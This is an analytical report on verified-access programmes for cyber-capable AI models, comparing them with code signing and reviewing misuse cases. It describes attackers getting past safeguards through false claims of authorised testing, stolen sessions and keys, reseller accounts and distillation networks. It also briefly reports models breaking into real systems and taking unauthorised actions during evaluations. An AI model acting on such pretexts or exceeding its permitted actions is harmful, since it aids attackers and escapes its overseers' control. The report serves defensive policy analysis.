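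This openness reduces developers' privacy. If a developer signs with a personal email address, the address stays in the log permanently. Projects can avoid this by signing through an automated build service, which records the project's identity instead. Even that may reveal too much for a developer who wants to remain anonymous.

CAs must use a log for website certificates, but Windows code signing has no equivalent requirement. Zhao and colleagues recommend that CAs adopt a similar log for signing certificates. A log of new certificates would also help with false identities, because a firm could find one issued in its name that it hadn't requested. But many of the firms that attackers impersonate don't publish software and would have no reason to check the log. It would help them only if the CA or a monitoring service contacted them, using contact details that the applicant hadn't supplied.

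## How does verified-user access to AI models work?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified-user access programmes for cybersecurity, and both require more from applicants before allowing riskier uses. They can check applicants' identities and qualifications fairly well, but confirming that a system's owner has agreed to a particular test is much harder, so they mostly rely on the applicant's word for that.

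### Why the companies don't block risky requests for everyone

A defender who finds a flaw in a program often needs to know whether an attacker could use it. One way to find out is to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and try it on a test machine. An attacker might ask an AI model for the same code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" is ambiguous, because the person asking may want to fix the flaws or exploit them.

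Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, divides risky cybersecurity requests into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have little or no legitimate purpose, and Anthropic blocks them for everyone. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, can also serve defenders. Anthropic blocks these by default too, but defenders can apply for an exemption, which makes verified-user access another kind of trusted exception.

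Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, though people can still use them to review their own code or fix known flaws. Classifiers, which are automated filters separate from the model, do much of this blocking and sometimes stop harmless work. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security practitioner van de Meer describes applying for verified access the same day a classifier interrupted a session with Claude Opus 5.5 and an older, weaker model took over. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger one.

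### How the programmes developed during 2026

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, while promoting the cyber abilities of its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

Anthropic started with a much smaller group of about 50 organisations. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could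 affect more than 100 million people.

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Between April and July, the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. The figure counts vulnerabilities found, whether or not they have been fixed, and in June Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

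Vetted organisations can also lose access to a model because of government decisions unrelated to their own conduct. In June, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. The government later lifted the restrictions, reports CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions on some of its most powerful*, which describes a dispute lasting weeks.

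By then, Anthropic had concluded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such capabilities, but Glasswing had about 200 members. In October, Anthropic merged it with the Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. The merged programme is still called the Cyber Verification Program, and users can now apply instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them.

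OpenAI also moved to tiered access. In June, it offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised offensive testing. In August, it introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

### What approval changes

A classifier may block a request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. A company can therefore help an approved user by loosening the classifier or by supplying a model trained to refuse less.

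At launch, OpenAI's Blue tier removed the classifiers' blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its Red tier gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as developing attacks that combine several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue may still help a lot with everyday defence, such as analysing malware, which the test wasn't designed to measure.

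Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone, while users have to apply for Mythos. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen the safeguards for biology. Biomedical organisations can apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

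Both companies can withdraw access more easily than a CA can revoke a certificate. An AI company usually handles requests on its own servers or through a cloud partner, so it can stop accepting them.

### Anthropic's three access tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the guide for applicants, sets out these tiers as of December 2026. All three include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
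|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
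| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

(Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. A red team is a group that does this by imitating real attackers.)

For Defense Access, an individual shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Every applicant describes their security work, and organisations attest that they have certain protections.

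One of these protections restricts how long API keys can last. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show which account it is using, so anyone who copies the key can use the account. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, which limits the damage from a theft, much as Microsoft's 72-hour certificates did. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the replacement Anthropic recommends, which issues short-lived credentials.

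From the same date, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login. A common example is a physical security key that works only with the real website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful.

Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login. Applicants must also attest that they use company accounts and company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network connections and carry out background checks. (Anthropic is inconsistent about API keys here. It has applicants attest that they replace keys every seven days, but its set-up instructions for the Claude Console, where developers manage their accounts, say that keys must be turned off.)

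Applicants for Red Team Access must then show that offensive testing is their work, and the evidence they need depends on the type of applicant. A company's in-house team, for example, needs evidence of a serious security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size and supply one sign of competence, which can be staff certifications, published research or a redacted internal test report.

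Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. An applicant has to show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier and don't need new approval for current models.

Anthropic may turn down an organisation even after confirming who it is. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons including the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or legally compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In these cases Anthropic is judging what might happen to the access later, which a certificate authority doesn't have to do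 when it checks a software publisher's name and address.

Some uses remain off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic;
- damage in the physical world;
- extortion;
- election interference;
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

### How OpenAI's programme compares

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
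| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Organisations only | Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Daybreak Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Newest models for individuals | Fewer blocks | Standard safeguards |
| Data retention | Required, with exemptions | Arranged separately |
| Use in products for customers | Needs separate approval | Only through a partner programme |

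The difference in models matters most to people who work alone. According to OpenAI's help page from late November 2026, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models. Reducing refusals on those requires Red, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher with Blue must therefore choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. They could use Mythos 5.2 with fewer blocks through Anthropic's Defense Access.

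OpenAI is stricter about how individuals log in. Each user needs at least one physical security key with a private key that can't leave the device. A passkey saved on a phone or computer doesn't count. When someone registers a security key, OpenAI checks information signed by the key to confirm which model of key it is. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply, and they can lose their approval if they later remove the key or turn off the required account security.

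A thief who tricks a user into revealing a password still can't log in. But this rule, like the hardware rule for signing keys, doesn't stop impostors.

Organisations follow a separate process. An organisation approved for GPT-6 Cyber can use it through OpenAI's API only from network addresses on an allowlist. For either tier, the standard safeguards stay on after approval until an administrator enables the access and, in most cases, the user turns it on for a request. Staff can therefore do ordinary work with the usual protections and switch to reduced refusals only when they need them.

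By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had fixed a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. Presumably some people had received access without a proper check. OpenAI has not said how many accounts were affected or what the fault was.

### Giving customers results instead of the model

A company can also let people benefit from a powerful model without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. In August 2026, Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product for scanning a company's own code. Customers choose the code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't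 give Mythos their own instructions.

This rules out many kinds of misuse, such as asking for a working exploit. It helps less when the customer scans someone else's code, because attackers can use a list of flaws too. Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone can download and scan it, and the supplier of such a product still has some reason to care who its customers are.

Anthropic draws the same line for members of the Cyber Verification Program who want to serve customers. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems and on independent research into flaws. Each service or product for customers needs its own approval:

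- In a managed service, the member's staff use Claude, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for Defense Access, and only with data retention switched on.
- Any other product, such as one that lets customers write their own prompts, is not yet eligible.

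OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak access, pass it on or build it into anything for customers. Security companies that want to build OpenAI's capabilities into their products need approval through a separate partner programme, which includes firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

### How a five-person testing firm would apply

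Suppose a manager and four testers run a small firm that companies hire to break into their networks. They registered it three years ago, and two of the testers hold recognised certificates in offensive security. They want Claude's help developing exploits, so they need Red Team Access.

Their subscription might be the first obstacle, because Anthropic's Team plan, an obvious choice for a small firm, qualifies only for Defense Access. The manager therefore applies from a Claude Console account, confirms her own identity and supplies the firm's registration details. She also attests to the security controls, which may take some work to put in place if the testers have been using their own laptops.

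Next she has to prove what the firm does. A better-known firm could show a single item, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws. Her firm has neither, so she needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about the firm's testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates;
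- a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed.

The firm only just meets the third condition. If one of the certified testers left, the firm would no longer qualify this way, although one recent CVE credit in its name could replace the whole list. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic might grant Defense Access in about two days while it continues to review the rest of the firm's request. That review should take two weeks but currently takes longer. If Anthropic refuses, the firm can reapply after seven days.

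Red Team Access alone would be of little use to this firm, because it covers only the firm's own systems and nearly all the firm's work is for clients. The manager must also register the testing service as a managed service. She explains how the service works and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. She can apply as soon as the firm has any tier, without waiting for the Red Team decision.

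After approval, she sets up a separate workspace for the testers named in the application. Every administrator, including her, counts towards the limit of 75 users. The testers can then use Claude on a client's network if the client has authorised the test, but they must review the results before the client sees them.

With OpenAI, the firm would apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI describes only in general terms what it may ask for, such as the organisation's security capabilities and intended work, so the manager would find it harder to predict the outcome. OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which seems to cover the firm's client work without a second application.

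### What the companies verify, take on trust and monitor

The companies can verify facts that somebody else has recorded. A government issued the manager's ID and registered the firm, and a certification body can confirm the testers' qualifications. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The contract or report is weaker evidence. A reviewer could check a client reference, but a fraudster could write a convincing test report, and redacting the confidential details removes much of what the reviewer could use to confirm it.

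Software enforces some of the other rules, so administrators can't forget or ignore them. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in the Claude Console, every workspace loses its special access until the number falls. A workspace also stays inactive until it meets the tier's technical requirements.

Anthropic takes other things largely on trust. It asks organisations to attest to background checks, network restrictions and control of their devices. In-house and government red teams also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Testing firms don't have to include that confirmation in their evidence, though the tier covers only authorised work. None of these steps requires Anthropic to see the permission for a particular test. A firm could pass every check honestly and still have an employee who uses Claude on a network that nobody has asked the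 firm to test.

To monitor for misuse, Anthropic requires members to let it retain data, and by default people review the flags that its automated systems raise. Most customers can't yet use the programme through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because it doesn't support these reviews.

Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep the exemption for internal work, even on Bedrock. They may have good reasons, such as keeping their code secret, but Anthropic presumably has less to examine if it later suspects one of them of misuse. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI treats data retention separately from Daybreak approval, but an organisation that uses GPT-6 Cyber without retention must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

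Even full records may not show whether a test was authorised. The reviewer would often need to see the client's written permission, which is in the testing firm's files, not in the conversation with Claude. The ban on stated malicious intent also does not catch users who hide their intent.

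## How has restricted AI access been misused so far?

Nearly all the publicly known misuse of AI models has involved ordinary accounts with the standard safeguards. Outsiders have also used a restricted model at least once, in April 2026, when a small group that Anthropic had never approved got access to Claude Mythos Preview. There seems to be no public report of a verified user misusing the extra access an AI company had granted, but the programmes are too new and their records too private for that to be reassuring.

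These situations test different safeguards. Someone who misuses an ordinary account still faces the model's normal blocks. An outsider who reaches a restricted model has bypassed the admission process. Only misuse of a verified account would show that the process had admitted the wrong person or missed an approved account changing hands.

### The April 2026 access to Claude Mythos Preview

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the Mythos model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), also had screenshots and a live demonstration.

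One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, which partly explains how they got in, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so they had it for at least 14 days.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment and had found no sign that the activity went beyond that environment. VKTR, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. No later public account seems to answer these questions. Bloomberg's source said the group did not use Mythos for cybersecurity, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed this.

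The weak point was that people outside the list of approved organisations could reach the model through their work for Anthropic. Nobody in the group had applied for access, so the group had not deceived anyone vetting applicants. This doesn't seem to be an ordinary case of stolen credentials either, since the contractor apparently took part.

David Lindner, security chief at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. Small individual risks do add up across a group that large. If 5,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-5,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. But this group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so a shorter list of partners might not have prevented it. Lindner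 also concluded that China must already have got into the model, but nothing in the published reports supports that.

### A failed hunt for an unreleased model

Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse so far, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved a Russian-speaking criminal group that had broken into hotel-booking and financial systems before turning to the AI industry.

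The group broke into an AI vendor's automated testing system and took the system's keys to several AI companies' models. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all failed.

Anthropic also reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. Like Bit9, vendors and evaluators are attractive to attackers because they hold access that the attackers can't get directly.

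In its other frauds, the same Russian-speaking group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. The documents and the people were real, so examining either more strictly would not have caught the fraud.

### Relay services that resell ordinary accounts

A relay service sends its customers' requests to an AI model through accounts it controls, then passes back the answers. The AI company may see only the relay service's account. Okta, a company that sells login software, found that these services typically offer discounts of 70% to 90%. Many customers want cheap access, or live in China and can't buy US models directly. Others want to hide who they are.

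One reseller says on its website that it can charge 5% to 15% of the official price because it pools accounts that come with free credits from a cloud company. Okta thinks the accounts probably come from fraudulent registrations. A configuration mistake on the site revealed that the reseller had 881 users, 872 of them active. A second reseller had fewer than 1,000 users. Both businesses are small, but Okta found several others, and the Chinese-language market appears to be much larger.

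The second reseller claimed to use credits meant for start-ups. Anthropic gives between $25,000 and $100,000 in credits to start-ups that apply and are approved. If the claim is true, someone obtained a benefit reserved for these start-ups and sold it to strangers. This is the closest parallel in Okta's research to misuse by a verified user, although the benefit was a lower price, not weaker safeguards.

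Okta also contacted a seller who wanted $40 for an account at an AI video company. The seller said a newly created account was better than a hacked one because the company was less likely to shut it down. Sellers of signing certificates made a similar pitch in 2017, when they advertised newly issued certificates instead of stolen ones. The offer of the AI account was a fraud, and a criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers.

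Customers of relay services take a risk too, because the operator can read everything they send. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked illegal resale of AI access to a rise in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The statement doesn't separate resellers from open models, which attackers can run without an account, so it doesn't show how much of the increase depended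 on resellers.

Okta, which sells passkey support, recommends that AI companies require a passkey (a login credential tied to a device or password manager) when someone opens an account. It had not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracked, but fraudsters may have avoided them only because few services require them at sign-up. Okta acknowledges that a passkey won't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

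None of these resellers is known to have sold verified access. Their customers get a discount and some anonymity, but the model still has its usual safeguards.

### Stolen sessions and API keys

When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a session cookie in their browser so they don't have to log in again for every page. Malware can copy that file. In August 2026, Anthropic began locking users out of their accounts after thieves stole their sessions this way, according to *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026). The thieves were using up the account holders' paid allowances, according to *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026).

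A Ukrainian news article, InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026), cites the security firm SpyCloud's count of more than 130,000 infections by one such program since August. The program looks for logins to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other services, but the count doesn't show how many AI accounts were stolen, since many of the victims may not have had one.

Someone who steals a valid session can get in without a password or a second login check. This limits how well physical security keys protect verified users, because malware can copy a session after the user has logged in properly. The harm then depends heavily on how long the session stays valid.

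Attackers also steal API keys, often from customers who have left them in public code or mobile apps by mistake. The September report gives several examples of stolen keys in use:

- A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. Of 42 organisations on the target list, the attacker got inside at least 14.
- People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
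- The group that was looking for an unreleased Claude model switched to a victim's keys as soon as it had them.

An attacker can resell a stolen key or use it to run a campaign that is billed to the owner and looks like the owner's activity. In all these cases, the keys came from Anthropic's customers, not the company's own systems.

Stolen API keys resemble stolen signing keys, but their owners are more likely to notice the theft. Signing malware with a copied key costs the publisher nothing, so the publisher may not find out for months. AI usage is billed to the API key's owner, so the theft should show up on the bill. InternetUA quotes a worst-case estimate from the security firm Sysdig of more than $46,000 a day. A thief who uses less could still go unnoticed at a company with a large bill.

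### Networks of fraudulent accounts that copy a model

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits others from doing it to Claude without permission. In its September report, the company accused seven Chinese AI developers of covert, large-scale distillation and gave figures for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
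|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

(The averages assume that "May to July" means all three months.)

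Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies generally went through relay services. These services opened thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and used stolen keys. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Fox Tempest had used its large supply of identities in much the same way.

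A single account in such a network may look ordinary. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests, fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's traffic was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

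Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. It can also require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This check follows suspicious behaviour, whereas a certificate authority normally checks identity before it has seen any behaviour.

These accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names and made the attributions itself. Earlier the same week, the NSA, CISA and the FBI had accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying US models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The agencies' accusation makes the general charge more credible but doesn't verify the numbers for each company.

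The only case in the September report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was a distillation campaign by Zhipu, which tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards made the attempt less productive. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because its staff thought those were less well protected. The safeguards seem to have protected Fable, but Zhipu still got some of what it wanted from the other models. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

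### False claims of authorised testing

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an espionage campaign. According to the company's public summary, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. They had ordinary access, and nobody had checked their claim, which anyone could have made, just as any web crawler can call itself ClaudeBot.

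*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude carried out many stages of the attacks itself instead of only giving advice. But according to the accountancy body ICAEW, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had made up usernames and passwords and had presented public information as secret.

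Verified-user access partly addresses this problem, because the AI company checks who the testers are instead of accepting what they type. But some of the attackers in Anthropic's September report had real connections to security work. One person linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that person had broken into and extorted. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was being considered for an offensive security role at another.

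Anthropic doesn't describe any of these people as verified users. But AI companies ask applicants for similar evidence, such as published research or credit for finding a flaw. Such evidence can show skill, but a skilled criminal may have it too.

The same ambiguity applies to software. The NCSC told organisations that attackers were using frameworks designed for red teaming. Such a framework sends an AI model much the same requests whether an attacker or a red team runs it.

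### What 832 banned accounts reveal

The largest published sample of misuse comes from Guru and colleagues at Anthropic. They examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm.

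Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. The researchers found that 560 of the accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

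Better detection could in principle account for the whole increase. Suppose 100 lower-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers are active in each half of the year. In the first half, investigators document 80 lower-risk and 40 higher-risk attackers, so 33% of documented attackers are higher-risk. In the second half, they again document 80 lower-risk attackers, but better monitoring lets them document all 100 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed. Nothing suggests that detection improved by that much, but the study's data don't rule out a substantial effect.

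The sample has other limits. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, so the 832 accounts are neither a random sample nor a full count of bans. One person may have had several accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may choose open models or those of other companies.

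The study also describes misuse of generally available models, so at most it shows what people have tried without special permission. It can't be used to estimate how often verified users abuse their access.

### No public case of misuse by a verified user

The lack of a known case is some evidence against widespread misuse. If many verified users had launched serious attacks soon after approval, at least one would probably have become public through a victim, a prosecution or the AI company itself. But the lack of reports doesn't show whether the rate of misuse is very low or moderate.

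One reason is timing. Anthropic's September report covers the period up to August 2026, two months before Anthropic opened Mythos to a wider range of applicants. Intruders spent six months inside Bit9 before Bit9 found out, and Fox Tempest ran its signing service for about a year. A verified user who began misusing Mythos in October might easily still be undetected in December.

The AI company also has most of the evidence and decides what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel, not typical ones. In the report, it says it found no malicious use of Mythos in cyber operations, although the period covered includes the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April. Both can be true if the group did nothing harmful with the model, but this means a report about malicious operations can leave out unauthorised access.

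Misuse by a verified user would also be especially hard to recognise, because Anthropic usually can't see whether a client agreed to a test. Even if Anthropic found abuse by one employee, it might settle the matter privately with the employer.

The small number of participants also makes a lack of public cases weaker evidence that misuse is rare. Before October, Anthropic's most capable models were available to about 200 organisations. If each had a 1% chance of containing someone who misused the access, and one in ten such cases became public, the chance of seeing no public case would be about 82%. Even if every case became public, it would be about 13%.

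OpenAI's identity-check fault is not a known case of misuse either, because the company did not report any harmful use of the affected accounts.

A different kind of incident has involved people who had permission to use the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security evaluations. An outside evaluation environment was connected to the internet because of a configuration mistake, and the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers in these cases were genuine and had not asked the models to attack outsiders, so even a perfect check of their identity and intentions would not have prevented the harm.

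## What do these histories predict for verified-user access to AI?

Attackers will probably get into verified-access programmes with stolen accounts and false identities, as they did with code signing, and some genuine members will misuse their access. AI companies have a better chance than certificate authorities (CAs) of stopping the abuse early, because they run the models themselves. This helps more against account thieves than against impostors and genuine members who misuse their access, whose credentials keep working until somebody notices what they are doing.

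### How far the comparison holds

A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time, whereas a signed file can still run on a computer that has never received the revocation notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the June export-control order at 5:21 p.m. and began removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. Certificate authorities have often taken weeks to revoke one certificate. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

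Suspension also can't take back help a member has already received. A working exploit obtained before the company closes the account will still work afterward. CAs can do more, because they can backdate a revocation so that Windows rejects malware signed weeks earlier. Closing an account therefore works best against an attacker who needs the model throughout an operation, and does very little against one who needed only a single good answer.

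An AI company can usually see what its customers ask for, whereas a CA never sees the programs its customers sign. But the company can look back only as far as its records go. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, partly to find people who get round the model's safeguards. If a thief went unnoticed for 66 days under such a limit, the records of the first 36 days would be gone unless the company had set them aside. Some members of Anthropic's verification programme are exempt from retention.

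Users often reach an AI company's models through other companies. Anthropic lets a member link up to ten Google Cloud projects or Amazon accounts, and offers two of its three tiers through outside platforms built on Claude. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that limiting a model to a few defenders makes their access a valuable target, and that the model's security then depends on every contractor and partner. The April access to Mythos Preview, reportedly through a supplier, fits that warning.

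The last difference is that attackers have substitutes for a verified AI account, whereas they cannot download a replacement for a certificate that Windows trusts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that these models are about eight months behind the best restricted ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, questions the evidence for such figures but agrees that the gap in cyber abilities has narrowed sharply. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper commercial models had also become much better at hacking.

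Substitutes such as open models make a stolen account less valuable but not worthless. If open models stay six months behind and verified members always get the newest model, a thief gains a six-month lead over anyone using an open model. Attackers who can manage with an older model have little reason to steal an account, so those who still try may be more ambitious.

### Four predictions

The percentages below are rough judgements, not calculations.

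| Route | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | By the end of 2027, there will be a confirmed public case of an outsider taking over a verified account and using its extra access | 80% |
| False identity | By the end of 2028, more outsiders will be getting verified access through false identities than through theft | 60% |
| Misused trusted tool | By the end of 2027, there will be a confirmed public case of an approved user turning the access on systems without permission | 60% |
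| Copied label | Through 2027, false claims of authorisation will still get help from ordinary models but will rarely open a verified tier | 85% |

### Stolen accounts

Thieves took signing keys even from careful companies, and they already steal ordinary AI accounts in large numbers. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, a post from the security firm Hudson Rock, counts more than 30,000 stolen corporate logins related to OpenAI. Hudson Rock sells protection against this kind of theft, and the figure doesn't show how many of the logins still worked. But if one in 1,000 belonged to someone with verified access, thieves would have had logins for more than 30 verified accounts.

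The best reason to doubt the prediction is that verified accounts are better protected than signing keys used to be. A thief can't copy the private key out of a physical security key, and a stolen API key that expires within a week is worth much less than a signing key that works for three years. Some thieves may also use open-weight models instead of stealing access. But physical security keys don't stop a thief from using a stolen session.

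Short-lived keys and hardware login are still the right safeguards here if sessions expire quickly too. A company could also ask for the physical key again before the riskiest requests, which would hinder a thief who had only a copied session.

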